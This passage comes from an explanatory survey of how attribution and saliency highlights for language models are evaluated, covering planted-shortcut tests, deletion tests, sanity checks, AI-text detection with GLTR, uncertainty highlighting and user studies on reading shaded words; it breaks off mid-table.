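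*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* averages the scores of all pairs of tokens in two sentences. This stops long sentences from scoring higher just because they have more tokens but, as with averaged reasoning steps, can hide a decisive word. A sum suits a developer who wants to know which sentence to edit, provided that they also check the scores of single tokens before concluding that a long sentence is at fault.

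Long passages also draw attention because they cover more of the screen. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found in informal use that the important passages were still easy to spot.

### Planted shortcuts

To measure how often highlights are correct, researchers need examples in which they know what the model relied on. They can't learn this by asking people to mark the important words, because the model may have used words that a person would ignore. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends tests in which researchers plant the cause themselves.

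Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with text classifiers. They copied some of the training texts, inserted made-up tokens such as "#0" and "#1", and let these tokens decide the label, whatever the text said. The additions made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if another special token is also present.
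- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The researchers then confirmed that the models had learned the rules. The models were at least 99.7% accurate on test texts that all contained a shortcut. Models of the same design trained without the shortcuts scored 50%, the same as guessing. Nothing else in those texts predicted the label, so the models trained with the shortcuts must have used the planted tokens.

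A good method should rank these tokens at the top. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single-token rule and the top two for the others. The texts are IMDb movie reviews, and the models are BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple additive formula to the model's resulting outputs.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
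|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Gradient length is clearly the best choice for BERT but a poor one for the LSTM when the rule involves two tokens. With the single-token rule, all four methods find the token in the LSTM every time, so testing only that rule would not have revealed the differences between them.

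Small choices within a method also change the results. Averaging the entries of a token's gradient, instead of taking the gradient's length, lets positive and negative entries cancel. On BERT, this cut the share of planted tokens found to between 0.34 and 0.46. For integrated gradients, the table uses BERT's mask token as the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, the single-token result falls from 0.99 to 0.59, the same as for gradient times input.

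Disagreements of this size can leave a developer with no usable answer. Bastings and colleagues found that, in one movie review sentence without a planted shortcut, gradient length gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the model was judging films by the names in them could have found evidence for or against that suspicion, depending on the method.

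The results come from one training run per model. The made-up token is also an unusually clear cause because it fully decides the label. Tenney and colleagues cite the study as recommending gradient length as a default, but that advice is based on BERT sorting texts into two classes. Gemma's sentence about quiche probably depended on many parts of the prompt at once.

### Answers that must have come from the prompt

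Newer tests use models that write text. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), Sun, Atanasova and colleagues gave models passages with false statements, for example that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. Without the passage, the model answers "Newport". If it answers "Ankara" with the passage, the answer must have come from the passage. In other versions, the passage was about something else, or two passages gave different answers.

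The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, on four datasets. They compared ablation, integrated gradients, the attention weights of one head in the last layer, and their own method, MechLight. MechLight selects the head whose direct contribution most favours the model's answer over the rival answer, using a measure like the one in the work on induction heads, and then shows that head's attention weights.

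One measure concerns the source of the answer. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether the model used the passage or its memory that disappears once someone knows the five highest scores. Another concerns the position of the answer word in the ranking. A method gets 1 if "Ankara" has the highest score, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. These are the results for a single passage that contradicts the model's memory:

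| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed | Score for locating the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Attention in the last layer | about 9% | 0.147 |

No method reveals much about whether the model used the passage. Integrated gradients does nearly as well as MechLight at locating the answer word but is much worse at identifying the source. The two results can differ because the researchers measured location only when the answer came from the passage. A method that highlighted "Ankara" every time, even when the model answered "Newport" from memory, would score well on location but reveal nothing about the source.

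With two passages, MechLight's highlights removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one the model had used, compared with 17.9% for ablation's. In long prompts, a passage's position also affected its score. Ablation and integrated gradients tended to give higher scores to the later passage, while the two attention-based methods gave higher scores to the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias, and Sun and colleagues cannot say how much of it comes from the models and how much from the methods. When a chatbot has several documents in its prompt, a passage may therefore be highlighted more darkly partly because of its position.

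MechLight also requires the rival answer in advance. Researchers already have it when they write both answers into the test, but the restaurant developer would have to supply one.

The researchers then inspected 50 failures per dataset, in which the model had copied the answer but the answer word was not among the five highest-scoring tokens. The highest scores often went to punctuation or words like "The" in short passages, and to names and descriptions near the answer in long ones. Some highlights fell on the question, which is not necessarily an error, since what the model should copy depends on the question.

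### Why deleting words can mislead

Most evaluations have no known cause to check against, so they delete words instead. They measure how far the model's confidence falls without the highest-scoring words (comprehensiveness) or how much of it remains with only those words (sufficiency). Sun and colleagues were surprised that integrated gradients and attention scored well on such tests, despite revealing so little about where an answer came from.

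As Bastings and Filippova warned, a text with words removed is unlike the training data, and that alone may change the output. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace this objection to earlier work by Hooker and colleagues but find it incomplete. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the prediction. The real problem, they say, is that the model has learned nothing about such text, so its response depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers with which training began.

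They give the example of a BERT model trained to judge single words as positive or negative. The researcher scores a word by replacing it with the mask token, which never occurred in that training, and measuring how much the probability drops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two training runs both give "wonderful" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.80. The word's importance is then 0.45 in one model and 0.15 in the other, although both treat "wonderful" the same way.

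Hase and colleagues propose also training the model on a copy of each training text, with the same label, in which uninformative tokens replace 50% to 95% of the words. This made the models much more robust to missing words but lowered their accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The method suits someone who is still training a classifier, but applying it to a finished chatbot would produce a different model from the one that needs explaining.

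They also compared explanation methods, giving each the same amount of compute. The comparison included a random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the set that does best on the deletion test. Only their own new search method consistently beat the random search; LIME and integrated gradients did not.

Deletion test results also depend on how the evidence is spread through the text. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), several methods did well on Llama-3.1-8B when one short passage contained the answer. On movie reviews, where the opinion is spread over many words, every method except the paper's own did much worse.

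### How many words a test keeps

Some newer tests avoid a sharp cut between kept and deleted words. They keep each token with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise set its vector to zero. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, show that this rewards methods for giving high scores to everything. These are results for Llama-3.1-8B on movie reviews, where a higher sufficiency score is supposed to mean a more faithful method:

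| Method | Average number of words kept | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM (Huang and Chan's method) | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention in the last layer | 17 | 0.052 |

Random scores come second because they leave the model with 80 words to work from, while integrated gradients leaves it with 18.

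Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Suppose four tokens have scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04, an average of 0.22. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which raises the average to 0.40 without changing the order of the tokens. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combine the results into one number.

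They ran the corrected test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets. Random scores now had the lowest average sufficiency in both models, as they should. The eight real methods were close together, between 0.459 and 0.505 in one model and between 0.419 and 0.467 in the other, and no method was best in both. When the test removed high-scoring words instead, Grad-ELLM had the highest average in both models, but random scores beat three of the eight methods in one model and two in the other.

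The methods did better than random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the text. This is a problem for highlighting, because a reader usually looks at only the few darkest words. Huang and Chan don't know whether the top words are in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task. Their test also sets vectors to zero, so the objection about unfamiliar input still applies.

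### Maps from a model with random weights

A saliency method may also produce much the same map whatever the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a check for this on image classifiers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. A model with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map that stays the same can't explain what the trained model has learned.

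Maps made from plain gradients changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation did not. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

In the maps that integrated gradients and gradient times input produced for a photo of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. The signs of the scores, however, were scrambled almost at once. The outline remained because both methods multiply a gradient by the input. For example, a black pixel with the value 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the gradient is.

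In another check, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on images with shuffled labels. The models memorised the labels but learned nothing that applied to new images. Integrated gradients maps for these models still showed the shape of a handwritten digit clearly enough that an analyst could have mistaken them for real explanations.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied the random-weights check to integrated gradients on BERT. The highlighting looked arbitrary after randomisation, so the method passed. VISTA would fail this check because it shades a prompt without running the language model, so randomising the model's weights would not change the shading.

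Passing a sanity check doesn't show that a method can find a known cause. When Bastings and colleagues tested integrated gradients on BERT with a baseline of zeros, it gave the planted token the highest score in only 29% of their short reviews. Whether a method fails can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested guided backpropagation on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and it passed. The paper still accepts that a map that doesn't depend on the model is useless for debugging it.

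### An impossibility theorem and its conditions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods cannot reliably answer certain questions about a model, however carefully someone computes the scores. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its average output for the baseline. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

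Suppose a model with one input outputs 0.7 when the input is 1 and 0.2 at the baseline of 0. Completeness requires the input's score to be the difference, 0.5, whether the output is rising as the input passes 1 or peaked earlier and is falling. A user therefore cannot learn from the score whether a slightly larger input would raise or lower the output. Two models can also behave identically around 1 but get different scores because their outputs differ at the baseline.

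The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a user wants to decide, using only the scores, which of two ways the model behaves near an example, such as rising or falling. For any decision rule, the lowest probability of a correct verdict among models that rise and the lowest among models that fall add up to at most 1. A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

The first condition is that the input can vary continuously around the example, with at least part of the baseline outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the example with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most methods give correct answers for them.

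The theorem covers the worst case, and the methods may work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients were sometimes much better on tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

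Bilodeau and colleagues did not test language models, and the theorem applies less directly to text because words don't vary continuously, although they expect the proof to carry over to inputs with more than a few possible values. Someone editing a prompt also wants to know the effect of a large change, such as removing a sentence, rather than a slight one. Complete scores can mislead about large changes too. In the earlier example with "puppy" and "barked", each word scored 0.5, but removing either one changed nothing.

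The theorem still allows some tests of whether a model's output is sensitive to an input. The plain gradient always works for a small enough change. For larger changes, a user can run the model many times with different input values and compare the outputs. This works for every model if there is a limit to how fast the output can change, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing the inputs by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, detecting this more than 90% of the time takes five runs for one input and about 20,000 for ten.

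Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then choose a method that answers it directly. The restaurant developer wants to know whether correcting one line changes the advice about quiche, and can find out by running the old and new prompts a few times each. The highlighting is useful if it reduces the number of lines to try.

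## Text coloured by token probability and by neuron activity

The dark shading in the restaurant prompt marked a sentence that had probably influenced Gemma's answer. Colouring text by how predictable each word was, or by how strongly a single neuron responded to it, does not show which words influenced a model's answer.

### Ranks in four colours

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is a tool that helps people spot machine-written text. The user pastes in a text, and a language model, usually not the one that wrote it, predicts each word. The public version offers BERT and the smallest GPT-2 model. GLTR colours each word by its probability rank among the model's predictions. The ten most probable words are green, the rest of the top 100 yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 red and all others purple.

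Here is an example with invented numbers, for a model that uses only the preceding words:

| | The | cat | sat | on | the | bishop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | none | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.00002 |
| Rank | none | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2,300 |
| Colour | none | yellow | green | green | green | purple |

"Bishop" is purple because the model considered 2,299 other words more likely.

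A green word can also be less probable than a yellow one. After "Merry", nearly all the probability goes to "Christmas", so the eighth most probable word may have a probability of only 0.0005 and still be green. "Cat" is yellow, although it is 40 times as probable. GLTR therefore has a second colouring, which compares each word's probability with that of the most probable word.

The method relies on programs usually favouring words near the top of the list when they generate text, because picking freely from the whole list makes the text less coherent. Gehrmann and colleagues used some GPT-2 texts in which each token was picked from the 40 most probable. If GLTR ranked such a text with the same model and the same preceding words, nothing in it could be red or purple.

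Human writers choose unlikely words more often than language models do. In a comparison of 300 articles, words outside GPT-2's top 100 were 2.41 times as frequent in the human texts as in the machine-written ones. A simple classifier that used only the share of words in each colour reached an AUC of 0.87, while one that used the words themselves reached 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen machine-written text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human-written one, so guessing gives 0.5.

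The researchers tested whether the colours help people by asking 35 students in a language-processing class to judge five plain texts and then five coloured ones, with a 90-second limit. Each set contained two texts by GPT-2, one by the *Washington Post*'s automatic reporting system and two from the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 54.2% without colours to 72.3% with them.

Three of the five texts in each set were machine-written, so a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%. Students scored 72% in the coloured round and below 60% in the plain round. Some of the improvement may also be due to practice, because the plain round always came first and was followed by a short tutorial on the colours. The study had no group that judged plain texts twice, which would have shown the effect of practice alone. Easier texts are an unlikely explanation, because the researchers assigned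 texts to the rounds at random.

### Why green no longer means machine

GLTR does not have access to the prompt a chatbot is responding to. If a user asks for a story about a cat that sits on a bishop, "bishop" is predictable from the prompt, but GLTR still colours it purple. Gehrmann and colleagues mention hidden prompts as a possible limitation. The missing prompt mattered less for GPT-2, which mostly continued a text in the same style.

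Chatbots also edit text that people have written, and much of the original wording can remain. *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?* (2023) shows GLTR's colours for a few samples. The colours differ noticeably between human text and text written entirely by ChatGPT, but hardly at all between human text and text that ChatGPT has polished.

Larger tests score texts automatically with log-rank, the average logarithm of the same ranks. In *DetectZoo* (2026), log-rank had an AUC of 0.99 for texts by Llama 3 in one dataset and 0.27 for texts by Qwen2-7B in another. For texts by GPT-4o, its AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.82 across datasets. An AUC below 0.5 means the machine-written texts tended to contain more surprising words than the human-written ones, so someone who took green as a sign of a machine would be wrong more often than right.

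The signal persists in some settings. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.86 for log-rank on five benchmarks. At the average of 0.76, log-rank still misorders about one in four pairs of human and machine text, which makes it too unreliable for accusing a student of cheating.

Detecting AI-written text is much harder when few false accusations are allowed. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used 23 model versions released between June 2023 and August 2026 to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They tested four public detectors, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which use token probabilities. At thresholds that flagged 1% of the human abstracts, each detector missed more than two thirds of the rewrites from every model version.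 The rewrites are a hard case because their ideas and some of their wording came from people.

Other methods can still detect machine-written text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models who had written a text. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, a commercial detector trained for the task, also caught 97%. One of the researchers works for the company that makes Pangram. The models also quote passages as evidence, such as a cliché, and token ranks cannot provide this kind of evidence.

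The students' score without colours is also out of date, since unaided readers now vary widely. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), the majority vote of five people who often write with chatbots was wrong about only 1 of 300 articles. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), by contrast, participants' ratings did not distinguish human-written from machine-written news.

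### Highlighting an assistant's uncertain words

Designers also use token probabilities to warn people about possible mistakes in a chatbot's answer. These probabilities come from the model that wrote the answer, with the prompt included, so there is no hidden-prompt problem. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes a tool that colours tokens in five probability bands, with dark green for 0.8 or more. According to the paper, auditors without technical knowledge can immediately see when a model is "guessing".

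A token's probability differs from the probability that a statement is true. Suppose a user asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model gives "The" a probability of 0.40 as the first word, "It" 0.35 and "Paris" 0.25. All three can begin a correct answer. Whichever word the program picks has a probability below 0.5 and looks like a guess, although the model is just dividing its probability among different wordings.

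*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in computer code, where a new variable could have many names, so each name gets a low probability. In one example, the highlighting marks a correct function name but not the error, a "1" that should be "-1".

Researchers asked 30 programmers to correct three short programs written by OpenAI's Codex. Each programmer worked once without highlights, once with the least probable tokens highlighted and once with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To choose the tokens likely to be edited, the researchers had nine other people correct the programs beforehand and marked the tokens that at least four out of six had changed.

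| Tokens highlighted | Average time | Tests the corrected program passed | Highlighted tokens left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% | none highlighted |
| Low probability | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% | 73.9% |
| Likely edits | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% | 35.3% |

The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, but the programmers were reliably faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted. They left almost three quarters of the low-probability tokens unchanged. The comparison favoured the likely edits, because these came from people who had already corrected the same programs. The result shows how useful highlights on the right tokens can be, but a real coding assistant would have to predict those tokens for programs that nobody has corrected yet.

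Colouring by token probability can also make most of a false answer look certain. In an example from *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025), a model asked for an explanation about Obama answers "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". Its confidence is close to zero up to "Harry Potter" and then rises almost to the maximum, because the rest of the title follows from its beginning. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses confidence at the first token to detect false answers, but warns that some falsehoods get high confidence even there.

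Some displays combine the tokens of a word by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, which can hide a single uncertain token. If a name consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 1, the average corresponds to a probability of 0.46. The display would show the name as about as likely as not, although the model gave the whole name a probability of 0.1.

### What people do with the warnings

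Highlighting can work well when the improbable tokens are the wrong ones. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an experiment in which 120 people used a search tool based on GPT-3 to choose between two cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. On a question where the tool tended to give a wrong measurement, 26% of those who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw measurements with a probability of 50% or less in red, and 58% of those who also saw the other measurements in green. Many people who saw red highlighting searched again.

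The researchers had arranged for the errors to have low probabilities by secretly giving the model the correct measurements for every search except the first one on the difficult question. The result shows that people respond to a good warning, but not that token probabilities usually provide one.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer difficult questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered first on their own and again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw tokens with a probability below 0.37 in red and other tokens below 0.61 in pink, colours that were not matched to errors in the advice. Another group saw plain advice with a sentence reminding them to verify it.

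For the law school questions, the table covers the cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| Advice shown | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong | Switched when the advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 66% |
| With uncertain tokens highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 56% | 71% |

The highlighting made people more likely to reject bad advice. Their acceptance of good advice also fell, from 66% to 52%, but that drop could be chance. The highlighting seems to have made them warier in general, and they rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Only the reminder, which did not point to any particular word, significantly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, and it did so only for the law school questions.

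In a more recent experiment, highlighting had the opposite effect on trust. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, showed 192 people answers to medical questions. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw uncertain words in red agreed with the answer 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% for those who saw plain text. They were no more accurate (64.8% against 65.7%). The researchers suspect the model's overconfidence was part of the reason. When a wrong answer has little red, readers can take that as a sign that it is correct.

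### How researchers label a neuron

Researchers shade text by neuron activity to find out what a part of the model responds to. They run the model on a large collection of texts and record the neuron's activity at every token. They sort the texts by the neuron's peak activity and print the top ten or twenty, with the darkest shade on the words where the neuron was most active. A person or another language model looks for something these top-activating examples have in common and writes a label, such as "song titles". Researchers use the same procedure to label learned features, the patterns from which they build attribution graphs.

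Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the label can depend on the collection. They used 624,712 sentences from four datasets and gave each sentence a single score per neuron, namely the neuron's value in BERT's final layer at the marker token that opens the input. These are the results for neuron 221 on three of the datasets:

| Dataset | Number of sentences | Top examples for neuron 221 |
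|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Historical events, in sentences that begin with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | A character takes something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone using only one of these datasets would have found a clear and convincing label for neuron 221. The neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

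The researchers also checked how easily people see patterns. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how each was chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from single neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real. However, they also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons in the layer. A convincing set of top examples is therefore no evidence that a neuron has a special role.

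BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are often neighbours, and a different dataset has different neighbours at its edge. Towns at one edge of a country are likewise often near each other and so have other things in common. The northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps and those in Egypt are on the Mediterranean, although latitude doesn't measure closeness to mountains or sea.

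Unusual sentences add to the effect. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. But the illusion remained when the researchers removed these questions, so outliers alone cannot explain it.

### Testing a label

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. It also helps to look beyond the top-ranked examples, since ten questions are only 0.006% of the Quora dataset. Displaying examples with medium, low and zero activity shows whether the labelled pattern fades gradually, stops abruptly or was never typical of the neuron.

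The BERT researchers did a version of this by counting words. They sorted each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance, this should happen for 1.7% of the pairs of neurons and words in a single dataset. It happened for 27.8% in the Quora questions, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets at once. That 1.9% is still far above chance for four datasets together, so some neurons do have a stable connection to certain words. Common words like "can" and "is" had the most such connections, which one would hardly have guessed from top examples.

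A stricter test is to predict the neuron's activity on new text from the label alone. The new text must include sentences that do not fit the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "song titles" neuron is strongly active in 90 of 100 new sentences about songs and in 900 of 10,000 others. Only about 9% of the 990 sentences with strong activity are about songs, so the label does not describe most of what the neuron responds to. If the test covered only sentences about songs, the label would look excellent.

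HeadVis applies the same ideas to attention heads, with statistics over many texts and checks on altered text, as in the "Ivory Coast" example.

A label that predicts a neuron's activity perfectly still doesn't show that the model uses the neuron. To test that, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes as the label implies. Kamath and colleagues ran this kind of test when they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature.

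Interventions can raise the same doubt as top examples. Some methods search for a direction in the model's vectors that changes the output when researchers replace the value along it. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that such a search can also produce an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that their definition of an illusion also rules out explanations most people would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method.

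## How people read highlighted words

A saliency map with correct scores can still mislead people if they misread the shading. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that a word's length and other features unrelated to its score changed how important people thought the word was.

### Rating a word by its shade

The first experiment used 150 short sentences from English online reviews, with each word shaded between white and red. The researchers recruited 50 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and presented the shading as the explanation of a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

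The researchers drew the scores at random for each participant instead of taking them from a model, so a word's shade had no connection with its length or meaning. Anyone who relied only on the shading would have rated long and short words alike.

No rating is correct for a given shade, since one person's 4 may be another's 5. Schuff and colleagues therefore looked for systematic differences by fitting a generalized additive mixed model to the 7,500 ratings. In simplified form, it is

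perceived importance = f₁(shade) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + adjustments for participant and sentence

Each f is a curve fitted to the data. The adjustments prevent a generous rater from distorting the curves. The model divides perceived importance, a continuous scale, into the seven ratings. In this experiment, one rating step was about 2 units wide on that scale.

Shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, so people mostly read the map as intended. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area, and then fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually as the experiment went on.

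Participants gave strongly positive or negative words higher ratings than neutral ones, although the random scores favoured neither. They seem to have based their ratings partly on which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. Another, however, gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it had the third-darkest shade in the sentence.

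The researchers repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. They then ran a third experiment with 60 new participants, English reviews and integrated gradients scores from a real model. The table shows which features had a statistically significant effect on the ratings:

| Feature | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
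|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | yes | yes | no |
| Rank of the word's shade within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Strength of sentiment | yes | not tested | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |

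Only word length mattered in all three. The effects of the other features may depend on the language, the task or the scores, and some may be chance findings because the researchers tested so many features.

In the German results, a rating step was about 1.7 units wide. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, or about a quarter of a step. Time expressions such as "today" scored 1.70 units, or about one step, higher than punctuation marks of the same shade.

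### Bars and corrected shading

The third experiment also compared ways of drawing the scores. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with a bar chart and 50 with corrected shading.

The bar chart gives every word the same space for its bar, regardless of length, and the bottom and top of that space mark fixed values of 0 and 1. With this format, the effect of word length disappeared. The researchers had expected the fixed values to also stop people from judging words relative to each other, but the effect of rank remained.

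The corrected shading uses the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how people will misread each word:

bias = u(s, x) − u(s, x_ref)

Here u is the predicted perceived importance, s is the shade, x is the features of the word and its sentence, and x_ref is those of a fixed reference word. The program makes a word paler if its bias is positive and darker if it is negative. It goes through the sentence repeatedly because changing one word's shade can change the ranks of the others.

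This replaced the old word-length bias with a different one that was about as strong. One reason may be that the reference word had about 25 letters, while the researchers had fitted the model only to words of fewer than 20. The upward drift in ratings disappeared with corrected shading, but this is weak evidence for the method because the drift was not statistically significant with ordinary shading in this experiment either. Most of the other biases remained with both alternatives.

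Corrected shading can also give different shades to two words with the same score, so a legend that translates shades into scores would be wrong.

### The word next door

If a map shades "New" dark and "York" pale, readers may see "York" as more important than its own shade implies, because the two words form one name. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested this with the same rating task and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed the answers of 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values from a real model.

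The study treated two neighbouring words as a phrase if they belonged to the same smallest grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often. A darkly highlighted neighbour could lead people to rate a word as more important (assimilation) or less important (contrast).

| Neighbour | Random scores | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| Left, same phrase | assimilation (p = 0.038) | no significant effect |
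| Left, unrelated | contrast (p = 0.002) | no significant effect |
| Right, same phrase | no significant effect | assimilation for pale words, contrast for medium shades (p = 0.01) |
| Right, unrelated | contrast (p = 0.049) | no significant effect |

With random scores, the results fit a simple account in which people read from left to right and treat a phrase as a unit. With SHAP values, the only kind of neighbour that had a significant effect was the one that had shown no effect with random scores. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other. The smaller number of participants may also have contributed. Either way, a designer can't rely on a rule such as "a word's perceived importance shifts towards that of its left neighbour".

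The neighbours' influence also appears to be small. The F statistic measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise. In the experiment with random scores, it was 581 for the word's own shade, 16 for word length and at most 1.5 for any kind of neighbour. Jacovi and colleagues call their study a "proof of existence" for one plausible setting, but it confirms the effect of word length with both random scores and SHAP values.

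### Faster checking and more accepted mistakes

Misreading a shade by one step matters little if highlights still help people make better decisions. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights meant to help people check a chatbot's answers. Its prompt, Highlighted Chain of Thought, tells a model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then put matching tags around the parts of its answer that use them. A program turns the tags into colours, so a number has the same colour in the question and in the calculation.

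The model writes these tags as part of its text, so they aren't computed from gradients, ablations or attention weights. A matching colour therefore shows that the model labelled two phrases as belonging together, but not that the first phrase influenced the second. The experiment tests how people respond to coloured text, whatever the colours are based on.

The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to maths problems and reading questions were correct. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes for each. The answers without highlights had the same text with the tags removed. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

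| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
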